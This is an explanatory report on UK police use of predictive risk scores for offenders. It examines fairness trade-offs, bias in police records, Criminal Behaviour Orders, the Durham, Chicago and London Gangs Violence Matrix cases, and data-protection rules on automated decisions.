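A model usually can't treat two groups equally on every measure. If police records show one group reoffending twice as often as another, a model with the same precision and recall for both will have a false positive rate about twice as high for the first group. Somebody has to decide which difference matters more, and the answer may depend on what happens to people who are flagged.

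All these tests also depend on police records. If police search one group more often and find more cannabis, its members will have higher scores and more recorded reoffending, and the model will look accurate. The force's list of variables for violent reoffending includes drug and weapons offences, which officers often discover by searching people. Repeating the test with only offences that victims reported would help show how much of any gap between groups comes from police activity, though victims do not report every crime either.

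Bristol City Council once argued that race could not feature in its models' results because it was not an input. Hurfurt replied that free school meals can stand in for race. Government reviewers warned in 2021 that the way the Bristol database flagged people could lead to indirect discrimination, according to The Bristol Cable.

### What an officer needs to see beside a score

Officers in the force Marciniak studied could see how much of a score came from probability, past harm and recent offences, which helps them check the record behind it. To judge how far to trust the forecast, they also need to know what it predicts, over what period, and how often forecasts about similar people have been right.

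The precision of the whole model is only a rough guide to one person's risk, because it averages over everyone flagged, from the top of the list to just above the cut-off. A more useful note might read: "Last year, police linked 30 in every 100 people with scores in this range to a new offence within six months. Among everyone scored, it was 5 in 100." The second figure matters because 30% sounds low to an officer who does not know how rare the event is. The note would also prevent anyone from reading a score of 80 as an 80% chance.

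Low scores also need a note. By the force's figures for general reoffending, fewer than one in 150 unflagged people reoffend, so an officer would usually be right not to worry about any one of them. Together, though, they account for two thirds of all reoffenders. Someone with no score may just have no recent record, and the screen should distinguish that from a low risk.

The officer should also be able to see when analysts last tested the model on new cases and whether its data have changed since. Avon and Somerset Police gives officers different amounts of training depending on how much they use a model, so some will have little else to help them judge a score. If one line on the screen had recorded the loss of the council's data, staff in Bristol would have known why the children were missing and had a reason to keep discussing them.

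## What happens to high-scoring people when support services are short of money?

A high score can lead to an arrest, an offer of help or a court order. In the force that Marciniak studied, the outcome depended partly on which officer handled the case. Detectives looked first for high-scoring people who were already wanted or under suspicion. Offender managers and neighbourhood officers could seek court orders or arrange support, including mental health support and help finding work. One interviewee described this choice as "take the carrot or we will beat you with the stick".

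A score can change how soon police look for a suspect, though it is not grounds for arrest. If two people are wanted for similar shop thefts, officers may look for one this week and the other when they have time, because of offences the first committed years ago. The interviewees thought this was obviously sensible. Marciniak raises the concern that officers who start from a suspect's record may prejudge the case. He also asks whether a victim should get a slower investigation because the suspect has a short record. He did not study how often either happens.

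### Criminal Behaviour Orders

Marciniak considers the Criminal Behaviour Order (CBO) the most relevant restrictive measure. It replaced the anti-social behaviour order (ASBO) for convicted offenders in England and Wales in October 2014. Police cannot impose one themselves. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Criminal Behaviour Orders*, a court can make the order only if the prosecution applies for it, and only in addition to a sentence or discharge, but the conviction can be for any offence.

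The Youth Justice Legal Centre (2021) sets out a two-part legal test for the order. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the offender behaved in a way that caused, or was likely to cause, harassment, alarm or distress. The court must also decide that the order will help prevent more of this behaviour, which is a lower bar than for the ASBO, where the order had to be necessary. A risk score does not meet either part of the test, so it influences the process earlier, when officers choose whose case to prepare.

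A criminal behaviour order can ban someone from begging in a particular area, contacting named people, wearing a hood or being drunk in public. It can also require them to do something, such as attend a course. Under *Criminal behaviour orders* (2014), part of the Anti-social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act, an adult's order lasts at least two years and can be indefinite. A child's lasts one to three years.

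Breaching a criminal behaviour order is a crime, with a maximum penalty of five years in custody or an unlimited fine, according to the Sentencing Council. *Criminal Behaviour Orders*, by barristers at Drystone Chambers, notes that a breach is often more serious than the behaviour that led to the order. Prosecutors' guidance says that an order should not be used to raise the maximum sentence for an existing offence. But an order can also make otherwise legal behaviour a crime, so someone banned from the high street can go to prison for walking down it.

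A breach might then raise the person's score. Marciniak does not report whether the software counts breaches as offences, but if it does, entering a forbidden street could affect the score much as the new theft did for the convicted murderer in the earlier example.

### From support to control

Marciniak is mainly concerned with what happens to people after officers select them. The force wanted its scores to prevent crime through support as well as control, and its business intelligence manager spoke of "getting upstream" of offending. But the cuts that made scores attractive also shrank the services that provide support. Police can still make arrests and seek court orders, so control becomes the easier option. Prevention then turns into selective incapacitation, which means preventing crime by arresting or jailing the people predicted to offend most.

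The claim about services is well supported for the years when the force introduced its scores, but some services have fared better than others since. Councils in England have cut spending on youth services by more than 70% in real terms since 2010–11, according to the charity YMCA. Dame Carol Black concluded in her 2021 review for the government that cuts had left drug treatment services "on their knees". Ministers responded with an extra £780 million for treatment over three years. Probation was still struggling in 2024–25, when the service met only 7 of its 27 performance targets, according to a 2025 National Audit Office report.

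Even where there is money, it may not last or cover everyone. *A joint thematic inspection of the effectiveness of diverting children from the criminal justice system* (2025) found that local services generally made good use of Turnaround, a government programme for children on the edge of the justice system, but that short-term funding limited their long-term planning. In Avon and Somerset, people accused of an offence can complete a 16-week programme called Chance to Change while police put the decision to prosecute on hold. It is open only to those aged 18 to 24, according to Avon and Somerset PCC's *OoCR Scrutiny Panel Report September 2025* (2026).

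There is less evidence that officers use control measures because support is missing. Marciniak's main example comes from the neighbourhood sergeant, whose team had recently obtained a criminal behaviour order against a man "wreaking havoc in the centre". The order excluded him from the main areas where he had been offending, and the sergeant thought the officer responsible wanted "to see him locked up". But the sergeant also said that people who repeatedly committed minor offences in the centre tended not to score highly, and Marciniak does not give this man's score, so he may never have been near the top of the list. The article also does not say whether anyone had tried to get him help first.

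Court orders also take work, as the sergeant made clear. Police can enforce a ban on entering the town centre by themselves, but a requirement to attend drug treatment is useless without an available place and someone to check attendance. A shortage of services could therefore lead to orders made up mostly of bans, even when everyone involved would prefer treatment.

Shortages also limit the use of prison to control offenders. Prisons in England and Wales came so close to full that, from September 2024, the government released many prisoners after 40% of their sentence instead of half. An officer who hopes to see a persistent offender locked up may find that the person is in prison for only a few weeks.

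Marciniak's interviews show how scores could lead to more arrests and less help, but he did not measure outcomes. A force could check whether this happens by counting how many high-scoring people it referred for support, how many the services accepted, and how many it arrested or took to court. If Marciniak is right, officers dealing with people with similar scores will probably rely more on arrests and orders in districts with long waiting lists for treatment than in districts with short ones.

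### Does it help to target the people with the highest scores?

The case for targeting comes largely from Lawrence Sherman, one of the criminologists behind the Cambridge harm index. In a 2007 article he argued that police could prevent more harm by concentrating on the "power few", his term for the small share of people and places responsible for most harm. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, cite some evidence for this from research in which targeting the most active offenders significantly reduced crime, but they also cite programmes that backfired.

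Bernard Harcourt, an American legal scholar, made the opposing case in *Against Prediction*, also published in 2007. He argued that the effect of police attention on crime depends on how people respond to it as well as how much they offend. Someone with a serious addiction may steal whether or not an officer visits. Other people may be easier to deter, and may offend more if they notice that police have stopped watching them.

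Suppose a town has 1,000 known offenders, and police move most of their attention to the 100 with the highest scores:

| | Offences a year before | Change | Offences a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high-scoring people | 400 | −5% | 380 |
| 900 others | 900 | +4% | 936 |
| Total | 1,300 | | 1,316 |

The scores in this example are accurate, since the highest-scoring people offend four times as often as the rest. Crime still rises, because 20 offences are prevented but 36 are added.

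Sherman would respond by counting harm instead of offences. Total harm falls if the average offence by a high-scoring person does more than 1.8 times as much harm as the average offence by anyone else. A gap of that size is plausible because a few people caused most of the harm in Northamptonshire. But membership of that group changed almost completely each year, so the gap is probably smaller for people police can identify in advance.

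Harcourt's objection has less force against prison, because a prisoner cannot burgle houses even if police visits and warnings would not have deterred them. But prison prevents burglaries only during the sentence, and only by people who would otherwise have offended. In a 1999 study cited by Saunders and colleagues, an American model for deciding whom to lock up for longer wrongly labelled many people as high-risk.

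The same reasoning applies to support. A drug worker with one free place should offer it to the person whose behaviour it is most likely to change, who may not be the person with the highest score.

### What Durham's Checkpoint trial tested

Durham Constabulary offered support to people in the middle of its risk ranking. The force's *Application for Goldstein Award* describes its Checkpoint scheme, which gives suspects a four-month contract instead of prosecuting them. Each person meets a "navigator", often a former drug worker or mental health specialist, who asks about problems such as debt, housing and alcohol and arranges help. The contract forbids reoffending and can include up to 36 hours of voluntary work. People who complete it avoid a criminal conviction, but those who break it can be prosecuted for the original offence.

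Only suspects whom HART rated as moderate risk could take part in the trial, so people with high scores could not get this kind of support, whatever the scheme's budget.

The force randomly assigned eligible suspects to Checkpoint or the usual process. In *Checkpoint*, Weir, Kilili and colleagues (2022) report results for 521 people. The share who reoffended was 10.3% lower in the Checkpoint group, and the risk of reoffending was 30% lower. The 10.3% is probably in percentage points, since a relative fall of that size would be hard to reconcile with the 30% figure.

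The force's award application reports a more flattering result, with 35% of the Checkpoint group reoffending compared with 48% of the comparison group. It covers only 356 people, nearly a third fewer than the full trial, and labels some of the Checkpoint group's figures "as delivered". This suggests that the force grouped people by what they received rather than what they were randomly assigned. Leaving out people who refused or dropped out would make the scheme look better, because they were probably less motivated to stop offending. The College of Policing's *Deferred prosecution scheme* warns of a similar problem in Devon and Cornwall, where 19% of people who completed a programme reoffended, compared with 40% of those who opted out.

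Weir and colleagues were evaluating their own force's scheme, but later research has had similar results. The University of Sheffield's *Police drug diversion* describes an evaluation completed in 2026 using data on more than 60,000 incidents from 13 forces. It found that people caught with drugs reoffended less if police sent them to education, treatment or support without giving them a criminal record. For children, the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Evidence Pack Targeted Prevention and Diversion* (2026) cites estimates that diversion cuts reoffending by between 14% and about 30%, though these are based mainly on American studies and older reviews.

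Support can also go unused where it exists. Bacon, Glasspoole-Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 221 people involved in drug diversion in three English police areas for *Implementation fidelity matters*. They found that frontline officers used their discretion to divert fewer eligible people than the schemes intended. They also cite a study of other out-of-court options in which lack of money for services was one of several obstacles. Some officers disliked the options, thought they took too long or did not know what was available. This complicates Marciniak's argument, because more money for services would not by itself make officers choose support.

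Checkpoint is good evidence that support can reduce reoffending, but it did not test whether scores help police choose whom to support, because everyone in the trial had the same rating. To test that, Durham would have had to offer some of its places using the forecast and others without it, then compare how many offences each method prevented.

### A list without a plan in Chicago

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The model behind the list estimated a person's risk of being murdered. It counted how many people arrested with that person later became homicide victims, and how many victims were one step further away in the same network of arrests.

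Commanders got little guidance on what to do with the names on the list. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings. The list did not come up in more than two thirds of them. When senior officers gave advice, it included finding ways to detain people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences and releasing them within hours. In most districts, the only intervention was to tell officers to make more contact with the people listed.

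The department would not let researchers choose names at random, so Saunders and colleagues compared the people listed with others who had similar ages, arrest records and networks. Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely than the matched group to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this figure is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. Police told the researchers that after shootings they had searched this list of potential victims for suspects, which may explain the difference.

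The predictions were also weak. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list, so successfully protecting everyone on it would have prevented fewer than 1% of the killings. The developers reported much better predictions from a later version. But John Hollywood, one of the researchers, thought the lack of a plan mattered too. He told ABC7 Chicago that a reviewer had said that if police just hand out a list, "no one should be surprised there wasn't a lot of results".

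### Has any UK force measured the effect on crime?

No UK force seems to have published a controlled test of whether using its risk scores reduces crime. Neither evaluation of the West Midlands dashboard compared harm in areas with and without it, and Durham's published results on HART are about its accuracy.

Restrictive orders are hard to test too. London's Metropolitan Police planned a randomised trial of knife crime prevention orders, which place enforceable conditions on people police believe are at risk of committing knife crimes. Prosecutors and judges made the final decision on who received one. The *Knife crime prevention order report impact evaluation* acknowledges that the two groups were not perfectly comparable because of problems in carrying out the trial.

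The closest thing to a measured effect comes from a review of London's Gangs Violence Matrix, which the Mayor's office published in December 2018. It found that people offended less after police added them to the database. This is weak evidence, because police are most likely to add someone after a burst of violence. Suppose a teenager commits one violent offence in most years but four in a bad year, after which police add him. If he commits one the next year, his offending has fallen by 75%, but it might have fallen as much if police had not added him.

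### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

The Metropolitan Police set up the Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots. It gave each suspected gang member a harm score based on violence in police records and intelligence, and sorted them into red, amber and green bands. In a 2018 report, Amnesty International found that more than three quarters of the people listed were Black and that about 40% had a harm score of zero.

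Police shared the list with councils, schools, housing providers and other services. In principle, this could have brought people help, but it also meant that the organisations a young person relied on could treat them as a gang member. Amnesty described a family whose landlord threatened to evict them unless their son, who had been dead for more than a year, left his gang.

In November 2018 the Information Commissioner found that the force's use of the Matrix had seriously breached data protection law. The Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, and the force shared far more data than it needed to. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people the force had removed from the Matrix, so officers could keep monitoring them.

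The Commissioner later fined Newham Council £145,000 because an employee had emailed an unredacted version, with details of 203 people, to 44 recipients. Rival gang members obtained photographs of it through Snapchat. Some of the people named became victims of violence that year, though the Commissioner could not establish that the leak was the cause.

The musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST, represented by Liberty, took the Metropolitan Police to court. In the November 2022 settlement, the force accepted that its operation of the Matrix had been unlawful and had breached the right to a private and family life. It also agreed to remove more than 1,000 people it had assessed as posing little or no risk of violence.

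The force closed the Matrix in February 2024 and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which ranks people by the violence linked to them instead of by gang membership. The new list neither requires nor applies a gang label. But the rankings still depend on police records and any bias in them.

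## Do rules requiring a human decision secure real scrutiny?

The Information Commissioner's case against the Gangs Violence Matrix was mainly about how police kept and shared the list. Data protection law also has rules on decisions that software makes without a human. Forces that use risk scores usually say that an officer always decides, and a decision with enough human involvement falls outside these rules. But the rules protect people from harmful decisions about themselves, whereas a ranked list mostly determines whose file an officer reads.

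### The law on automated decisions

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act governs how police use personal data for law enforcement. As first passed, *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018) barred a force from taking a "significant decision" based solely on automated processing, unless the law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this general ban with sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, confirms in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) that all the 2025 Act's data protection provisions were in force by 19 June 2026.

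The new sections depend on two definitions:

- A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on the person, or a similarly significant adverse effect.
- A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A force has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to analyse or predict things such as a person's behaviour.

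A force can now let software take a significant decision about a person if the force gives them information about the decision and lets them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result.

The old ban now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Such decisions still need the person's explicit consent or legal authority. This restriction would cover a model that used mental health records, but normally not a score based only on offences, like the one Marciniak studied, because criminal records are not on the Act's list of sensitive data.

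Police can also withhold the four safeguards where providing them would, for example, prejudice the prevention or investigation of crime. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Withholding the safeguards is sensible when a suspect would flee or destroy evidence if warned. But the only check then happens inside the force, after the decision, and the person may never learn that there was anything to question.

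### What counts as meaningful involvement?

The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can do so in regulations if Parliament approves. The regulator's page for police, ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, asks for careful analysis of all the available data, not "just a token review", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. However, the page still describes the old ban, and the regulator has marked the page as under review.

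The ICO gives more detailed advice in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making (ADM) that it published on 31 March 2026 and consulted on until 29 May (ICO, 2026). The draft explains the general data protection rules, not Part 3 (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026), so it applies to police only by analogy. However, both sets of rules define a solely automated decision in the same way.

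Under the draft, a reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take account of the data behind the result, and have the authority to change that result. The review has to happen for every person before the decision takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement.

### Three officers and one list

Suppose software ranks 500 offenders and a team has time for only ten. The table applies the ICO's draft tests to three ways the team could use the ranking.

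| What the officer does | Meaningful involvement? | Do the four safeguards apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the case file before deciding whether to act | Yes, with enough training and authority to reject the name | No |
| Approves the top ten names unread | No | Only if being chosen has a significant adverse effect |
| Never sees the 490 people below the cut-off | No | Rarely, because being left off the list seldom harms the person left off |

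An officer who opens the file can agree with the software every time and still pass the test. The test would also be unlikely to detect when an officer has the authority to reject a name but is afraid to use it, a fear Marciniak's interviewees would understand.

Approving ten names without reading them is a token review, so in effect the software has chosen them. Whether that is unlawful without safeguards depends on what the police do next. An offer of help with housing probably has no significant adverse effect, but an arrest does. However, the arresting officer must personally have reasonable grounds for suspicion, and only a court can impose a Criminal Behaviour Order. The force could therefore argue that the list was only a first step and that humans made every decision with a significant effect.

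This argument is weaker when the selection itself denies someone an opportunity. In Durham, only suspects whom HART rated moderate risk could join the Checkpoint trial, and losing a chance to avoid a conviction is surely significant. In its draft, the ICO also advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they cannot tell which people a decision will seriously affect. Officers are in that position when they don't yet know which of the ten people they will help and which they will arrest.

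The third case is the hardest for the law to cover. The manager who chose to stop at ten was making a decision about workload, not about the person ranked eleventh. The ICO distinguishes software that applies a simple human rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, from software that evaluates a person, such as a lettings platform that rates would-be tenants. A risk ranking also evaluates people, so nobody has meaningfully considered the eleventh person.

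Someone left off the list will usually be glad to be left alone, though it could harm them if the list decides who gets drug treatment or ranks victims for protection. But if someone left off the list goes on to attack a stranger, the stranger has no rights under the law on automated decisions, because the stranger was not the subject of the decision. The law therefore does little about false negatives, which are also the mistakes officers are least likely to notice.

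### More human involvement, fewer rights

When an officer properly reviews each name, the four safeguards no longer apply, so these sections do not require the force to tell the person about the decision or offer a way to contest it. That is reasonable if the review was careful, but the person cannot tell whether it was, because a force that wrongly described a token review as careful would withhold the same information.

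The ICO's page for police describes solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. This is true if an officer's formal approval counts as human involvement. If involvement requires the officer to have considered the data, nobody can tell how rare these decisions are without finding out how officers use the lists.

The 2025 Act made it slightly harder to check how officers review a list of names, because forces no longer have to log why staff looked at personal data. They must still record when staff looked and, as far as possible, who they were. An auditor could therefore find out that an officer approved ten names without opening any of the files, but might not learn why another officer opened all ten. The Act also made checking easier in one way. The ICO can now compel witnesses to attend interviews, so it could ask officers directly how they reviewed a list.

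Judges have given little guidance. *AI and Policing*, an article on the legal blog Panopticon, notes that in 2026 the courts discussed AI in public decision-making for the first time in more than five years. Both that case and the previous one were about facial recognition, which raises different questions from a ranking that officers consult in a meeting.

### Professional rules and public registers

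Police also have their own rules, which are not laws but cover more uses of a score than the Act does. Oswald and colleagues, who included two people closely involved in HART, turned Durham's experience into a checklist called ALGO-CARE. The letters stand for advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. Under "advisory", a force asks whether an officer keeps the discretion to decide. Under "granularity", it asks whether the categories and data are detailed enough for the decision, a question relevant to HART's use of postcodes.

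ALGO-CARE applies whether or not a decision is legally significant, and it prompts a force to ask these questions before it starts using a tool. But the force answers them itself, and a manager could truthfully say that all three officers in the example had discretion. The checklist would be more useful if the force had to answer the questions again after six months, with figures for how many files officers had opened.

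In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces' leaders, agreed a covenant on AI. Chiefs publicly promised to use AI in ways that are lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. A force that breaks the covenant faces no legal penalty. The 2025 RUDI guide is advice and is not legally binding either.

The College of Policing's official guidance, Authorised Professional Practice, covers data-driven technologies. Officers are expected to take account of it and should have a good reason for departing from it, so an inspector or a complaints investigator can ask for that reason. Only legislation, such as the Data Protection Act, the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act, strictly binds a force, but a court could consider professional guidance when judging whether a force had acted reasonably.

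Outsiders cannot check whether police forces follow any of these rules if they don't know that a tool exists. Central government departments must publish records of certain algorithms they use, but police forces do not have to. According to the government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a new police register will describe what each tool does, why the force uses it, its risks and how the force reduces them. In the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*, police chiefs said they expected a first version of the register in autumn 2026.

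Ministers expect every chief constable to complete the register. They promise to "act where this is not the case" but do not say how. They also expect the register's disclosure policy to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which police already use to withhold details of their methods.

A register could also omit tools if forces interpret its terms differently. Avon and Somerset Police told one freedom of information requester that it did not use "predictive policing technology", yet the force has published a list of predictive data science models, including several for reoffending. It may have understood the phrase to mean a commercial product or a map of future crime. The register could avoid this problem by asking what forces' software does, such as whether it ranks people by what they might do, instead of asking forces to choose a label.

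### What can an ethics committee do?

West Midlands Police published its committee's papers, and without them the public would know far less about the offender tool's weak predictions or the proposal to score people whom police had never charged. The committee's questions slowed the project, but its members could only advise the force.

The committee also reviewed designs and evaluations rather than day-to-day decisions. It could recommend that officers never select someone on suspect data alone, but its members were not present when a sergeant chose names. To supervise those choices, they would need regular figures on which names officers rejected and why.

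Avon and Somerset had less outside scrutiny. In March 2016 its ethics committee advised the force to tell the public why and how it was processing their data for predictions. According to Wilding and Burgess, the committee does not seem to have discussed the subject after 2017. The force's data science ethics group had never met by June 2026. The force said this was because no model had raised an ethical issue.

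This explanation gets the process backwards, because spotting ethical issues is a large part of such a group's job. Somebody in the force must have decided, without the group's advice, that there were none. But in 2021 officials from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, had reported "ethical tensions" in the Bristol project for which a police data scientist had built risk models. They warned that "legality is not the same as legitimacy".

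The force told Wilding and Burgess that a police expert in the subject reviews each model before officers use it. A burglary specialist may well notice an implausible list of burglars, but is not especially well placed to judge whether the public would accept the use of a family's school and housing records. Elle Pearson, who has interviewed more than a dozen police and council staff about the programme, said a single person might be creating the risk models in some cases.

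### John Pegram's attempt to find out

John Pegram, who leads the police-monitoring group Bristol Copwatch, learned of Avon and Somerset's Offender Management App in 2023, years after the force had created it. He suspected that he was on it. In 2017 police had arrested him at an anti-fascist protest for striking an officer in the face. The officer conceded that the blow appeared accidental, but a court convicted Pegram of assault.

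In early 2024 he asked the force how it was using his data, and the force refused to say. Months later, after he had hired solicitors, it confirmed he was on the app but would not elaborate. In 2025 it added that he had a profile but no risk score. That July, his lawyers told the force he intended to bring a legal challenge. Wilding and Burgess reported no ruling by June 2026, and the force declined to comment on the case.

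Pegram wants the force to delete his details and scrap the programme. The rules on automated decisions would probably not have helped him, because he had no score and could not identify a decision. He relied instead on the general right to see one's own data, which police can restrict to protect their work. Since the 2025 Act, forces can also take longer over complex requests and need only make reasonable searches.

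Access to records matters because records can be wrong. CrowdJustice's fundraising page *Help hold police to account for a 2018 data protection breach* gives Pegram's own account of an earlier dispute. He says that in late 2021 he found a Police National Computer entry about his conviction that named the wrong officer and described a punch, although the courts had found reckless contact. The entry may not have affected the app. But an officer who checked his file against a score would have had no reason to doubt the entry, and Pegram could correct it only because he had seen it.

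Getting even this partial answer took more than one request, help from a firm of solicitors and about a year. Most people listed on the app are unlikely to go to that trouble, and many will not know the app exists.

### National plans

In its January 2026 Police Reform White Paper, the government promised £115 million over three years for AI and automation in policing. Part of this pays for PoliceAI, a national centre that launched in June 2026 with £75 million in funding. The College of Policing hosts PoliceAI, which will later move into a planned National Police Service.

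PoliceAI's laboratory will test and compare tools so that chief constables can make better-informed choices. This could fill a serious gap, since few forces can afford to evaluate a model properly, and Durham gave up HART partly because of the work involved. But risk scores are not among its first priorities. *Launch of PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing* lists trials of software that sorts and summarises digital evidence in up to ten forces, along with tools for analysing CCTV. The government's factsheet also does not include scoring individuals among the uses of police AI that the government considers most promising.

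PoliceAI will also not judge whether it is ethical for a force to use a tool. That decision remains with each chief constable, who answers to an elected commissioner until the government abolishes and replaces those posts. A chief constable could therefore have excellent national evidence about a model's precision while nobody outside the force is responsible for deciding whether to allow its use.

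Sir Andy Marsh, who ran Avon and Somerset Police while it was expanding its predictive work, now heads the College of Policing. He told an interviewer that the College was examining about 100 AI tools already in use, including some for predictive policing. He said it would test them rigorously and then spread the ones that work "like wildfire". Under government policy, forces should assess an algorithm robustly before using it, so the College's tests are coming late for these tools.

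Marsh has also discussed V1000, a proposed national ranking that would use AI to identify the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls in England and Wales. GB News' *Police chiefs could trial 'Minority Report policing' to identify and catch criminals* described the proposal, drawing on his interview with The Telegraph. The government's June 2026 factsheet does not include it, so it is best treated as an idea that a senior figure supports, not settled policy.

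London already has a smaller version. The Independent's *Counter-terrorism tactics used against predators who attack women* reports that the Metropolitan Police began using the Cambridge harm index to assess about 35,000 people reported each year for crimes against women and girls, and pick out the 100 most dangerous. The index measures past harm, so it is not strictly a forecast. Cheshire and Merseyside police are studying whether data analytics can identify high-risk offenders of this kind, in a project due to finish in July 2027, according to the College of Policing's *Testing the use of advanced data analytics on large-scale police data*.

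A national list of 1,000 men would average about 23 for each of the 43 forces. Officers could read all those files thoroughly, so the plan could easily meet the legal test for the men on the list. No force would have time to do the same for everyone just below the cut-off, even though a single old offence might separate the man ranked 1,000th from the man ranked 1,001st.

### Should Britain ban these tools?

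Amnesty International UK called for a ban on predictive policing in a 2025 report, and Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk profiling in June 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026), Amnesty objects that the systems discriminate and that their misleading results may violate human rights law. *End Pre-Crime*, from the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, adds that acting on a prediction undermines the presumption of innocence. It also argues that communities police already watch closely are more likely to be flagged, which leads to more policing of them.

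Human review does not fully resolve the concern about bias, because officers check a score against the same police records used to calculate it. An officer could follow all the legal and professional rules and still pass on the bias in those records.

Ministers and police leaders mainly reply that the technology makes policing more effective and that they can use it responsibly. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, called AI "the future of policing". Alex Murray, PoliceAI's interim director, promised to explain how its chosen tools work, how it evaluates them and what safeguards they have. These replies address transparency and testing better than they address the objection that police should not predict individuals' crimes at all, even with an accurate model.

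The stronger argument against a complete ban is that police would still have to choose whom to deal with first. Without a score, they would rely on memory and many of the same records, and their errors would be harder to measure. In domestic abuse cases, officers' own risk grades were barely better than guessing. But this only supports using a model that has outperformed officers in a fair test, and most of the tools forces use have no published result showing that.

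The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply in Britain, bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a criminal activity. If Britain adopted the same ban, police forces would again argue about how much the human had contributed to the assessment.

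In 2019 Liberty wanted forces to abandon predictive tools altogether, but it has since moved towards regulation. On its current campaign page, *Predictive policing*, it asks for compulsory independent testing, a named person accountable for every AI-assisted decision, and a ban on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory. It also wants police to tell anyone affected by such a decision, which would close the gap in the Data Protection Act that lets a force not tell them once an officer is involved.

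Liberty proposes making PoliceAI the regulator that enforces all this. That role would sit awkwardly with PoliceAI's other job, which is currently to speed up the adoption of AI, and with its place inside a College whose head wants to spread AI quickly. A separate regulator would have less reason to overlook a popular tool's failings.

These conditions would be stricter than they sound. For example, Liberty's proposed ban on police use of systems nobody can audit would have ruled out Bristol's child exploitation models once their code went missing.
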